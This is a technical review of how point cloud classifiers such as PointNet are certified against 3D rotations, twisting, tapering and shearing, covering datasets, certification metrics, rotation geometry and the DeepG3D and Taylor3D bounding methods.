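# Certifying Point Cloud Classifiers Against 3D Rotations, Twisting, Tapering and Shearing

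## Point cloud classifiers and what a certificate promises

A point cloud is an object or scene recorded as a set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates. A chair might be 1,024 such points. The data doesn't record which points are neighbours on the same surface, and the points have no order, so shuffling the list doesn't change the chair. Software makes some clouds by scattering points over the faces of CAD models, which are shapes that people draw on a computer as meshes of small faces. Others come from sensors, usually depth cameras indoors and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) outdoors. Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation*, call point clouds arguably the most popular format for 3D shapes. They also note that real scans contain noise, background clutter and holes where one thing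 hides another, while clouds sampled from CAD models contain none of these.

A point cloud classifier takes a set of 3D points and returns a label, such as "chair" or "airplane". The label should stay the same when the object is rotated slightly, but often it changes. Small unexpected rotations can come from equipment offset, system instability and measurement errors (*Rotation Perturbation Robustness in Point Cloud Analysis*, 2024). An attacker can also cause them just by manipulating the position or orientation of a sensor, as Chu, Li and Li (2022) point out in *TPC*, a paper on statistical guarantees for these classifiers.

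### PointNet

Work on certified guarantees for point cloud classifiers relies heavily on one network, *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016). It reads the points directly, without first converting them to a voxel grid or rendered images. The main difficulty in designing it was that point clouds have no order, so the network has to give the same answer for all n! orderings of n points.

PointNet solves this in three stages. A small stack of layers, with the same weights for every point, turns each point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, called features. Global max pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. If three points have the feature pairs (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5), pooling returns (0.7, 0.9). A few ordinary layers then turn the 1,024 pooled numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Because a maximum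 does not depend on the order of its inputs, the label does not depend on the order of the points.

The pooling step matters a great deal in practice. On a standard benchmark of 40 object categories, Qi and colleagues got 24.2% accuracy from plain layers applied to the raw unsorted list, 83.8% with average pooling and 87.1% with max pooling. (The full PointNet reaches 89.2% with T-Nets, small sub-networks that try to align the input, but verifiers based on linear bounds cannot handle these efficiently and work on the version without them.)

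Max pooling keeps one winning point per feature, so at most 1,024 points determine the pooled features, and removing the rest of the cloud would not change the label. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. This robustness to missing points does not help much against rotation. The per-point layers work on absolute coordinates, and a rotation changes the coordinates of nearly every point, so all the features can shift at once and different points can win the maximum. PointNet's architecture makes it invariant to point order, but it must learn to handle rotation, so its behaviour under rotation has to be checked.

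### Datasets and preprocessing

Three datasets recur in this literature:

- ModelNet40 contains 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, with 2,468 held out for testing. It comes from ModelNet, the collection that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, built.
- ScanObjectNN, from Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, has 2,902 real objects in 15 classes, cut out of indoor scans, so that parts are missing and bits of background remain.
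- ShapeNet-Part has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories and serves a neighbouring task, part segmentation, in which the network labels every point (wing, chair leg) and not the object as a whole.

ScanObjectNN is the harder of the two classification sets. In *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022), a second paper on statistical guarantees, PointNet scored 85.94% on ModelNet40 and 71.35% on ScanObjectNN. Most certificates are for ModelNet40, which contains clean synthetic objects.

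Before a cloud reaches the network, the usual pipeline centres it on the origin and scales it to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. During training it also turns each object by a random angle about the vertical axis. Centring cancels translation, because if the chair moves three metres to the left, so does its centre, and subtracting the centre removes the move. Scaling cancels a change of size in the same way. For this reason, Chu and colleagues leave out translation and scaling, as do Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, which introduced the verifier 3DCertify.

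Centring works reasonably well for complete objects, but a scan that catches half a chair, or a chair and some floor, has its centre in the wrong place, so the network receives a shifted chair. Pérez and colleagues applied translations after normalisation. On ModelNet40, the average shift they could certify was 0.07 for PointNet and 1.32 for CurveNet, a newer network whose training had included random shifts. PointNet on its own is therefore rather sensitive to translation, and the claim of invariance applies only to the whole pipeline, including normalisation.

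Random rotation about the vertical axis during training shows the network many orientations. This makes a stable answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because it doesn't cancel the rotation of an input. Robustness to rotation about that axis therefore still has to be proved.

### The transformations, written out for one point

All the transformations here move each point separately, using the same parameters for the whole cloud. The table shows where they move the point (0.6, 0, 0.5), with z as the vertical axis.

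| Transformation | Where (x, y, z) goes | Parameters | Where (0.6, 0, 0.5) goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rotation | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z) | θ = 30° | (0.52, 0.30, 0.5) |
| Shear | (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z) | θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 0.2 | (0.65, 0.10, 0.5) |
| Twist | (x cos(θz) − y sin(θz), x sin(θz) + y cos(θz), z) | θ = 60° | (0.52, 0.30, 0.5) |
| Taper, as in 3DCertify | (sx, sy, z) with s = θ₁²z/2 + θ₂z + 1 | θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.2 | s = 1.11, so (0.666, 0, 0.5) |
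| Taper, as in TPC | (sx, sy, z) with s = 1 + θz | θ = 0.2 | s = 1.10, so (0.66, 0, 0.5) |

A z-rotation turns the object about the vertical axis. Rotations about x and y have the same form with the coordinates swapped, but combining rotations about different axes is harder because their order changes the result. A shear slides each horizontal slice sideways in proportion to its height, like a deck of cards pushed from the top.

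A twist rotates each point about the z-axis by an angle proportional to its height. The example point is at z = 0.5, so a twist of 60° turns it by 30° and moves it to the same position as the rotation did. The matching point at z = −0.5 turns by 30° the other way and ends at (0.52, −0.30, −0.5). A "twist of 20°" therefore turns the top and bottom of a unit-sized object by up to 20° in opposite directions.

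A taper widens the object above the origin and narrows it below, or the reverse if the parameter is negative. Substituting θ = θ₁²/2 + θ₂ into TPC's one-parameter formula gives 3DCertify's two-parameter formula. If both of 3DCertify's parameters range over ±0.2, they cover exactly the same tapers as TPC with θ from −0.2 to 0.22. At ±0.5 the upper end would be 0.625, which is no longer a negligible difference. Under the same nominal bound, the two-parameter claim is therefore a little stronger.

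Of the four transformations, only rotation preserves the object's shape. The mathematics of certification doesn't determine whether a heavily tapered cup should still count as a cup.

### What a certificate says

Let P be the point cloud, θ the transformation parameter or parameters, f(P, θ) the transformed cloud and N the network. A certificate for the range l ≤ θ ≤ u guarantees that N gives f(P, θ) the same label for every θ in the range. Equivalently, the score for that label must stay above the score for every other class throughout the range. The ranges in the literature nearly always contain θ = 0, so the certified label is also the one N gives the untransformed cloud.

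The guarantee covers only one object and one network, for one transformation over one range. It also applies only to the recorded points. When a real chair turns in front of a fixed camera, the camera records new points and loses sight of others, whereas f just moves the points already recorded. The formula therefore matches a tilted sensor better than a turned object.

Testing many angles cannot replace a proof. For a z-rotation of up to 60° either way, checking each whole degree takes 121 runs of the network, and the label might still flip somewhere between 17° and 18°. A finer grid shrinks these gaps but doesn't close them, and with three angles instead of one, even the one-degree grid needs about 1.77 million runs. A bound on how fast the scores can change would cover the angles in between. If the margin between the top two scores never changes by more than L per degree, and the grid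 spacing is s degrees, then a margin above L·s/2 at every grid angle rules out a flip between them. The hard part is finding a bound that is both valid and small enough to be useful. Chu and colleagues certify tapering in roughly this way, using a grid of parameters and a mathematical bound for the space around each one.

Random sampling has a similar weakness. If the label holds at 1,000 angles drawn at random from the ±60° range, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.3% of the range. That is decent evidence that the label will survive accidental rotations. But 0.3% of 120° is 0.36°, and an attacker who can choose the angle needs only one where the label fails.

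A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is right. A network that labeled every object a chair would get a certificate for every object and every transformation, so it matters how certificates are counted. The certified ratio is the share of correctly classified objects that are certified. The certified accuracy is the share of all test objects that are both correctly classified and certified. For example, if network A labels 170 of 200 test objects correctly and a verifier certifies 153 of those, its certified ratio is 153/170, or 90%, and its certified accuracy is 153/200, or 76.5%. If network B labels only 120 of the 200 correctly and the verifier certifies 114 of those, its certified ratio is higher, at 95%, but its certified accuracy is 57%. The ratio mostly reflects how well the proof method works on a network, while the accuracy matters more to someone who wants to use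 the network.

Published figures include both certified ratios and certified accuracies. Lorenz and colleagues report ratios, so their headline 95.7% for z-rotations within ±60° is a share of the objects that the network already classified correctly. Chu and colleagues prefer certified accuracy and convert that figure to 81.0%, which amounts to multiplying it by about 0.846. The result depends on which objects are used to measure the network's accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues used 100 test objects, and their rotation percentages all correspond to whole numbers of objects out of 92, which suggests that the network classified 92 of the 100 correctly and that 88 of those were certified. Certified accuracy on the 100 objects would then be 88%. The 81.0% presumably comes from applying an accuracy measured on a larger set.

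### Four kinds of evidence

A deterministic proof is the strongest guarantee available for a given object. 3DCertify, for example, encloses all the clouds that a range of transformations can produce in a region with linear boundaries, carries that region through the network, and checks that every possible output has the same winning class. If the check succeeds, no transformation in that range changes the predicted class. If it fails, the object may still be robust, because the region also contains clouds that none of these transformations produce, and one of those may have caused the failure.

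Statistical certificates come from randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with its average answer over many random perturbations of the input. If one answer has a clear majority, a theorem gives a range of parameters over which the answer cannot change. The average cannot be computed exactly, so the method estimates it from samples and attaches a confidence level, 99.9% in the work of Chu and colleagues. Unlike the test with 1,000 random angles, which left some angles in the range unchecked, this guarantee covers every angle, and the remaining doubt is whether the samples gave a misleading estimate. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, which needs many runs of the original network for each prediction.

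One can also build the network so that rotating the input does not change its output. Some architectures describe each neighbourhood of points relative to local axes that turn with the object, and others keep features that rotate with the input until a final step removes the orientation. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, measured how far a network's internal description of an object drifts as a rotation about the vertical axis grows from 80° to 120°. On ModelNet40, the drop in cosine similarity was 0.259 for PointNet and −0.0003, effectively zero, for RIConv, a rotation-invariant network. Rotation-invariant designs remove the need for a certificate against rotation at any angle, up to numerical error. They are not invariant to twisting, tapering or shearing, which change the distances between points. They also seem more sensitive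 to random noise, under which RIConv drifted about three times as far as PointNet (0.447 against 0.143).

The remaining methods test robustness without proving it, from benchmarks at fixed angles to attacks that search for the worst angle. The rotation tests of Chowdhury and colleagues use 20°, 40°, 60°, 80° and 120° about each of three axes. For a network without built-in invariance, good results on these tests apply only to those angles. A single angle that flips the label, however, shows that no sound deterministic method can certify that object on that network over any range containing the angle. If an attack flips 30 of 100 correctly classified objects within ±5°, no such method can reach a certified ratio above 70% for that network and those objects over that range.

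## Why rotations in three dimensions are hard to bound

Proving that a label stays the same under every rotation in a range starts with bounding where the points can go. The difficulty of this step depends mostly on the number of angles. A point cloud is easier to bound than an image when there is only one angle, but with three the bounds get looser, and the usual remedy of splitting the range into small cells takes a great deal of computation.

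### One angle in an image, one angle in a point cloud

To rotate an image, software works out where each pixel of the new image lay in the old one and reads the brightness there. That spot usually falls between pixels, so the software blends the four nearest values, which is called bilinear interpolation. As the angle grows, the spot moves along an arc over the old image. For a pixel 14 places from the centre, a 60° turn gives an arc almost 15 pixels long that crosses about 19 grid lines. At each crossing the set of neighbours changes, and so does the interpolation formula. The brightness can rise and fall many times along the arc, with a kink at every grid line.

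In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aim to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. They treat the exact set of rotated images as intractable, so they enclose each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the angle. According to *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), the nonlinearity of rotation makes it "intrinsically a much harder problem" for images than small independent changes to each pixel.

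A point cloud has no grid, so a rotated point takes its new coordinates directly. Pérez and colleagues therefore drop the interpolation step from their method. Under a z-rotation by θ, the new x-coordinate is r cos(θ + ω), where r is the point's distance from the axis and ω is its starting angle. This is a single wave, and a range of ±60° covers a third of its period. Because the curve is smooth, 3DCertify can use the Taylor remainder to bound how far it deviates from a straight line. The Taylor remainder needs second derivatives, which an interpolated pixel doesn't have at its kinks.

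The points are as easy to bound for rotations about x or y as about z, but the share of objects certified differs a lot by axis. When Pérez and colleagues ran 3DCertify on its 64-point PointNet, it certified 54% of objects for ±15° about x and 67% for ±15° about y, against 96% for ±60° about z. This is probably because the network was trained with random rotations only about z, so its predictions are less stable under rotations about x and y, even when the bounds on the points are good.

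### Rotations about different axes do not add

Rotations about one fixed axis add, so turning by a and then by b is the same as turning once by a + b. This fails when the axis changes. Chu and colleagues give the example of 10° about x followed by 10° about y, which is not 20° about the axis midway between them. Their formula for combining two rotations gives a turn of 14.1° about an axis 3.5° below the xy-plane. In the opposite order, the angle is the same but the axis lies 3.5° above the plane.

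The discrepancy is small for small angles, and the two orders above leave the object in positions that differ by a turn of only 1.7°. But the gap grows roughly with the product of the two angles, and with 60° about each axis the two results are 58° apart. With 90° about each axis, turning the point (0, 0, 1) at the top of the object about x and then y sends it to (0, −1, 0), while turning it about y and then x sends it to (1, 0, 0).

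Certifying each axis separately doesn't certify combined rotations. Suppose a chair is certified for ±10° about x and, separately, for ±10° about y. In the plane of the two angles, those certificates cover only two crossing line segments and leave the rest of the square uncertified. A certificate also depends on the order of the rotations. A ZYX-rotation turns the object about x, then y, then z, and a certificate for that order over some box of angles covers a slightly different set of rotations from a certificate for the reverse order.

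### Coordinates become products

Write α, β and γ for the angles about x, y and z. Pérez and colleagues list the coordinates after a full ZYX-rotation, and the new x-coordinate is

x′ = (cos γ cos β) x + (cos γ sin β sin α − sin γ cos α) y + (cos γ sin β cos α + sin γ sin α) z.

It is still smooth, but a linear function of the angles now has more to miss. Expanding for small angles, in radians, and keeping terms up to second order gives

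x′ ≈ x − γy + βz − ½(β² + γ²)x + αβy + αγz.

The first three terms are linear, so a linear relaxation captures them exactly, and the remaining terms go into the error. Terms such as ½β² also occur in rotations about a single axis, but the products αβ and αγ occur only when the angles vary together. These products come from the cross-derivatives, which measure how the effect of one angle changes with another.

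The products of angles are harder to bound than the squares. If every angle stays within ±φ, then ½β² lies between 0 and φ²/2, while αβ lies between −φ² and φ², an interval four times as wide. At ±5°, a product is at most 0.008, which is small next to an object of radius 1. At ±60°, it can reach 1.1, more than the object's radius, and a single pair of linear bounds over that range of angles would be useless.

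### The arc and the box around it

The simplest bound ignores the angles and gives each coordinate its own interval. The sketch shows, from above, the path of the point (0.6, 0) as it turns by ±60° about the vertical axis, and the box that the two intervals form.

```
 y =  0.52   *-------------------+
             |         *         |
             |               *   |
             |                  *|
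 y =  0      |                   *
             |                  *|
             |               *   |
             |         *         |
 y = -0.52   *-------------------+
          x = 0.30            x = 0.60
```

The point can only be at the positions marked by stars. The right-hand corners of the box are 0.79 from the axis, although the point never leaves the circle of radius 0.6. With three angles, the arc becomes a patch on a sphere and the box becomes three-dimensional. Such a patch also appears in *GOGMA* (2016), a method for aligning two 3D scans.

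Interval bounds lose more precision by ignoring how different points move together. If two chair legs are at (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0) and the chair turns by up to 30° either way, each leg's y-coordinate ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, but the two always sum to zero. The intervals allow both legs to be at 0.3 at once, which no rotation can produce, so the sum can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Linear bounds keep most of the connection because they express both coordinates in terms of the same angle θ, in radians. The first leg's y-coordinate stays within 0.014 of 0.6θ and the second's within 0.014 of −0.6θ, so their sum stays within 0.028 of zero. This cancellation matters for the final scores because PointNet's layers after pooling add up features that come from different points.

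Cohen and colleagues note that intervals are linear bounds with zero slopes. When a 64-point cloud rotates about the z-axis, 128 coordinates change, and the possible clouds form a single curve in 128-dimensional space. The interval box around that curve has 2¹²⁸ corners, nearly all of them distorted shapes that no rotation produces. A verifier that uses the box must show that the network classifies these shapes correctly too.

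Lorenz and colleagues compared interval and linear bounds on the same network with the same 2° cells. For z-rotations within ±60°, intervals certified 54.3% and linear bounds 95.7%. For ZYX-rotations within ±5°, intervals certified none and linear bounds 58.7%. They also tried a refined interval method, which Mohapatra and colleagues had devised for images, with 15,625 implicit splits of the range. It certified only one object (1.1%) for the same ZYX-rotations.

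The collapse makes sense because a box lets every point move independently. Within a 2° cell on all three axes, each coordinate of the point (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) can move by about 0.014 from its middle value. In a separate experiment, Lorenz and colleagues could not certify any objects on a PointNet with ordinary training when each coordinate could shift independently by up to 0.01.

### What splitting costs

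Splitting cuts the range of angles into cells and certifies each one separately. If every cell passes, the whole range holds. It works because the bounds improve quickly as cells shrink, and Cohen and colleagues found it a very effective way to gain precision for images too. With one angle it is also cheap. With more angles, the verifier needs a cell for every combination, so the counts multiply. For 2° cells they are:

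| Range of each angle | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5° | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| ±10° | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ±20° | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| ±60° | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 |

Each cell needs its own run through the network verifier. Lorenz and colleagues report an average of 56 seconds per run on a 64-point cloud at their fastest setting. At that rate, certifying one object would take just under an hour for ±60° about one axis, about two hours for ±5° about three axes, and 140 days for ±60° about all three.

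Pérez and colleagues published similar timings. On a CPU, 3DCertify took about 13,300 seconds to process its 100 test objects for ±1° about x, which requires one cell per object, and 89,300 seconds for ±10°, which requires ten. The time rose less than tenfold, presumably because the verifier can stop processing an object at the first cell that fails.

Faster hardware extends three-axis rotation ranges much less than one-axis ranges. Cohen and colleagues made an image verifier's bound computation up to 526 times faster by rewriting it for graphics processors. If an entire point cloud verifier gained that much speed, a one-axis range could grow 526-fold in the same time, but a three-axis range could grow only about eightfold along each axis, because 8³ is 512.

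Tightening the bounds is more efficient than splitting the rotation range into smaller cells. In a 2° cell, interval bounds let a point 0.6 from the axis move about 0.01 either way, while linear bounds leave an error band about 0.0001 wide. Halving the cell's width halves the width of the interval but quarters that of the band. To match linear bounds at 2°, interval bounds would need cells over 100 times narrower, which with three angles means over a million times as many cells.

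### Boxes of Euler angles and balls of rotations

The angles α, β and γ are Euler angles, and a range of ±φ for each makes a box. The other common description is axis-angle form. Any 3D rotation, even one composed of several turns, equals a single turn about some axis, so it can be written as a vector that points along the axis and whose length is the angle. In this form, the set of all rotations of up to 10°, which this literature calls general rotation, is a ball of radius 10°.

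All 3D rotations can be represented as a ball of radius 180°. *Go-ICP* (2016), a method for aligning scans, encloses that ball in a cube and repeatedly divides the cube into smaller ones. This is practical for alignment because the search needs only the best rotation and can discard any cube that can't contain it. A certificate has to hold on every cube, although a verifier doesn't have to divide a cube further once it has passed.

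A lemma of Richard Hartley and Fredrik Kahl, proved in detail in *On the Relation between two Rotation Metrics* (2015), shows that the turn from one rotation to another is never larger than the distance between their axis-angle vectors. Every rotation in a 2° axis-angle cube is therefore within 1.73° of the rotation at its centre, wherever the cube lies. For Euler cells, the distance depends on where the cell lies. At β = 0 the corners of a 2° cell are also about 1.73° from the centre, but at β = 60° some of them are about 2.2° away, because the axes of the x and z turns are closer to parallel.

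The box also allows larger rotations about some axes than others. With a range of ±5° per angle, it allows only 5° about the x-axis, but its corners are rotations of 8.5° or 8.8° about a diagonal axis. A box is the natural description for a mount with separate limits on yaw, pitch and roll, while a ball seems more sensible for a sensor that someone has knocked in an unknown direction.

To compare certificates over the two shapes, one needs to know how they nest. Chu and colleagues prove that the box ±φ lies inside the ball of angle 2φ, for φ up to 90°. The proof goes through the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a rotation by θ equals 1 + 2 cos θ. A large angle means a small trace, so it is enough to find the smallest trace in the box. For a ZYX-rotation the trace is

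cos α cos β + cos β cos γ + cos γ cos α + sin α sin β sin γ.

(Reversing the order of the axes flips the sign of the last term, which makes no difference to the minimum.) Hold β and γ fixed and let α vary. The trace is then a constant plus a wave, (cos β + cos γ) cos α + (sin β sin γ) sin α. Since cos β + cos γ is not negative, the wave peaks somewhere between −90° and 90°, and its lowest point is 180° from the peak. The range of α is too short to have that lowest point in its interior, so the minimum is at one end, α = φ or α = −φ. The same argument applies to β and γ, and so the smallest trace is at a corner of the box, where it equals 3 cos²φ − sin³φ. For every rotation in the box, then,

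cos θ ≥ (3 cos²φ − sin³φ − 1)/2 = cos 2φ + (sin²φ − sin³φ)/2 ≥ cos 2φ,

where the last step holds because sin φ is at most 1. Hence θ ≤ 2φ.

The factor of 2 is exact only at φ = 90°. At φ = 5°, the furthest corner of the box is a rotation of 8.8°, so a ball of 8.8° contains the box. The 10° ball has about one and a half times the volume of the 8.8° ball. For φ below 90°, any rotation of up to φ about any axis has all three Euler angles within ±φ, so the ±5° box also contains the 5° ball.

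Chu and colleagues use the inclusion to turn certificates for general rotations into certificates for ZYX-rotations. Their certified accuracy for ZYX-rotations within ±5° is 69.2%, the same as for general rotations up to 10°. For general rotations up to 5°, it is 78.5%. A method that certified the box directly would probably give a figure between the two, so 69.2% understates the smoothed network's robustness on the box.

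Pérez and colleagues certify a region with a third shape. They add uniform noise directly to the three Euler angles, and their theorem bounds the sum |α| + |β| + |γ|. The resulting region is an octahedron with a sixth of the volume of the box that limits each angle to the same bound. It lies inside the ball of rotations up to that angle, since three successive rotations can't turn an object by more than the sum of their angles.

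| Region with a nominal 5° | Condition | Largest total turn | Volume, relative to the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler box | each angle within ±5° | 8.8° | 1 |
| Axis-angle ball | total turn up to 5° | 5° | about 0.52 |
| Octahedron | absolute angles sum to at most 5° | 5° | about 0.17 |

A certificate "for 5°" is thus strongest for the box and weakest for the octahedron. An octahedron would need a nominal size of 15° to cover the whole ±5° box. With a single axis, all three regions are the same interval, so this difference doesn't affect figures for z-rotation.

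## Deterministic proofs: linear bounds on the moved points

To enclose the positions that the points can reach, 3DCertify computes two functions of the transformation parameters for each coordinate of each point. Over the whole range, one stays at or below the coordinate's true value and the other stays at or above it. Both are linear, because the network verifiers that 3DCertify uses (DeepPoly and LiRPA) take linear bounds as input. For one coordinate f of a point p, the task is to find slopes w and offsets b such that

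w_l·θ + b_l ≤ f(p, θ) ≤ w_u·θ + b_u for every θ in the range.

If there are several parameters, w holds one slope for each. A cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates, so it needs 384 of these functions. A z-rotation needs only 256 because it does not change the heights.

A bound that fails at one angle invalidates the certificate, and a valid but loose bound can prevent a robust object from being certified. Lorenz and colleagues built two relaxations, DeepG3D and Taylor3D. Both give valid bounds, and they differ mainly in how much computation they need.

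### DeepG: fit a line to samples, then correct it

DeepG3D adapts DeepG, a method for images that Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted to replace an approach that bounds a transformation one operation at a time (a sine, then a product, then the interpolation between pixels), accumulating slack at each step. For image shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, interval bounds on each operation certified no images, linear bounds on each operation certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%.

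DeepG treats the whole transformation as one function of its parameters. Among all lines that stay below this function, it tries to find the one closest to it on average. This problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each parameter value, so DeepG first solves an easier problem and then adjusts the solution to satisfy all of them.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with the brightness of one pixel as an image of a handwritten digit rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°). At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program, which is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, finds the line that stays at or below these five values with the smallest average gap. This line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7. The line isn't a valid bound yet, because the brightness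 may dip below it at angles that DeepG did not sample.

DeepG then works out how far the line can rise above the true curve. As with a grid of test angles, it uses a limit L on how fast this difference can change to cover the angles between those it checks. If the difference is d at the centre of a cell of width s, it can't exceed d + L·s/2 anywhere in the cell. DeepG keeps splitting the cell with the highest such ceiling until no ceiling exceeds the largest difference found so far by more than a tolerance ε. In the example, ε is 0.02 and the largest difference found is 0.08. Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle. DeepG finds the upper bound the same way, with the signs reversed.

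With one parameter, the linear program doesn't need a solver. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would shrink every gap. So it is enough to find the best slope through each sample. From the sample at 0.1, the slopes to the four later samples are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line shallower than −0.9 would pass above the last sample, so the best slope for a lower bound is −0.9, which gives the same line as before.

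Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's bounds approach the optimum. With enough samples, the average gap is, with high probability, within ε plus any chosen small amount of the best possible. They also measured how quickly this happens for images, using rotations of ±2° combined with scaling of ±5%:

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between the bounds | Images certified | Time for the bounds |
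|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes almost no extra computation and gives most of the improvement. After that, forty times as much computation adds less than two percentage points.

### DeepG3D: the same method for points

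DeepG is simpler for points than for pixels. The function to bound is a coordinate of the moved point, with no interpolation, and each point is bounded separately. Lorenz and colleagues leave the rest of DeepG unchanged and supply only the derivatives of the new transformations, which the method uses to compute L, its bound on the slope.

The derivatives come as Jacobians, which are tables of first partial derivatives. For a z-rotation by θ, the derivatives of the three coordinates with respect to the angle are

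(−x sin θ − y cos θ, x cos θ − y sin θ, 0).

The appendix of the 3DCertify paper prints z as the last entry, which must be a slip, since a rotation about the vertical axis doesn't change a point's height. DeepG3D also needs the derivatives with respect to the point itself when transformations follow one another. A twist after a taper acts on the tapered point, so the chain rule has to include how that point moves.

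For the x-coordinate of the point (1, 1, 1), with θ within ±1°, the best linear bounds have slopes close to −1. The difference between such a line and the true curve changes by at most about 0.0176 per radian, and the range of θ is 0.035 radians wide, so an even grid needs about 30 cells to find the largest difference to within 0.00001. The tolerance has to be this small because the best linear bounds are only 0.00015 apart, far less than the tolerance of 0.01 that worked well for images.

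Thirty evaluations take little compute for one angle, but with three angles, an even grid with 30 cells along each would have 27,000 cells for every bound. DeepG's search avoids most of them because it splits only the cells that might still contain the maximum. It can also shrink a cell to one of its faces when the difference only rises, or only falls, along some parameter. Lorenz and colleagues warn that the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

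### Taylor3D: a tangent plus a bounded error

Taylor3D takes the tangent to the coordinate's curve at the middle of the range and adds a constant margin on each side, so it needs no sampling or searching.

Let t = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint of the parameter range. If f is differentiable, then

f(p, θ) = f(p, t) + Σᵢ (θᵢ − tᵢ) · ∂f/∂θᵢ(p, t) + R(p, θ).

The first two terms form the tangent, which is linear in θ because the derivatives are fixed numbers once t is fixed. All the curvature is in the remainder R. If f also has continuous second derivatives, Lagrange's formula gives

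R(p, θ) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (θᵢ − tᵢ)(θⱼ − tⱼ) · ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ(p, ξ),

where ξ is some parameter value between t and θ. The formula guarantees that ξ exists without saying where it is, so Taylor3D allows for every ξ in the range.

It bounds R with interval arithmetic, which applies each operation to ranges of numbers. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7], and the product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. This gives constants L_R and U_R with L_R ≤ R ≤ U_R. The linear bounds are the tangent plus L_R and the tangent plus U_R, so they are parallel, whereas DeepG3D's lower and upper bounds can have different slopes.

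Interval arithmetic never leaves out a possible value, but it often includes impossible ones, because it treats two appearances of the same variable as unrelated. Multiplying [−h, h] by itself gives [−h², h²], although a square can't be negative. Lorenz and colleagues handle squares separately and get [0, h²]. Some excess remains, for instance when sin ξ and cos ξ occur in the same expression. In Taylor3D, that excess enters only through the remainder, which has a factor of about h²/2, where h is half the width of the range, so it is very small in a small cell.

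### The remainder for one point

Lorenz and colleagues work through the z-rotation of the point (1, 1, 1) for θ between −π/2 and π/2, which is ±90°. (A point of a normalised cloud would lie closer to the origin, but the ones keep the arithmetic simple.) The midpoint is t = 0. The new x-coordinate is cos θ − sin θ, and its tangent at 0 is 1 − θ. The second derivative is −cos θ + sin θ, so

R = ½θ²(−cos ξ + sin ξ).

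Over this range, −cos ξ lies in [−1, 0] and sin ξ lies in [−1, 1], so by interval arithmetic their sum lies in [−2, 1]. The factor ½θ² lies in [0, π²/8], so the product lies in [−π²/4, π²/8], or about [−2.47, 1.23].

These bounds are valid but too loose to be of much use. At θ = −90° the upper bound allows x to be 3.8, although the point is never more than 1.41 from the axis. The true remainder, cos θ − sin θ − 1 + θ, ranges from −1.57 to 0.

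At ±1° the bounds are much tighter. Here h is 0.01745 radians and ½θ² is at most 0.000152. The range for −cos ξ shrinks to [−1, −0.99985] and the range for sin ξ to [−0.01745, 0.01745], so their sum lies between −1.0175 and −0.982. The remainder is then between −0.000155 and 0, so the two bounds are 0.000155 apart. A plain interval for the same coordinate is 0.035 wide, over 200 times as wide.

The next table repeats the calculation for other ranges. Its last column gives the average distance between the best possible linear bounds. DeepG3D approaches this limit as its samples increase and its tolerance shrinks. For this point, the best upper bound is the tangent at 0 and the best lower bound is the line joining the two ends of the curve. The average distance between them is 1 − cos h.

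| Range of θ | Plain interval | Taylor3D | Best linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1° | 0.035 | 0.000155 | 0.000152 |
| ±5° | 0.17 | 0.0041 | 0.0038 |
| ±10° | 0.35 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| ±30° | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ±60° | 1.78 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| ±90° | 2.41 | 3.70 | 1.00 |

Up to about ±10°, the factor ½θ² makes the Taylor3D band widen roughly with the square of the angle range, and the band is 4.3 times as wide at ±10° as at ±5°. At ±1° it is within 2% of the narrowest possible linear band, so even a perfect DeepG3D could hardly improve on it. At ±60° it is more than twice as wide as the narrowest linear band, and at ±90° it is looser than a plain interval, so Taylor3D depends on splitting for wide ranges.

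t is the midpoint of each cell, so it is 31° in the cell from 30° to 32°. The upper bound on x there is 0.3421 − 1.3722(θ − t), and the lower bound is the same line lowered by 0.000056. The band between them is about a third as wide as the one around 0°, because the curve is straighter near 31°.

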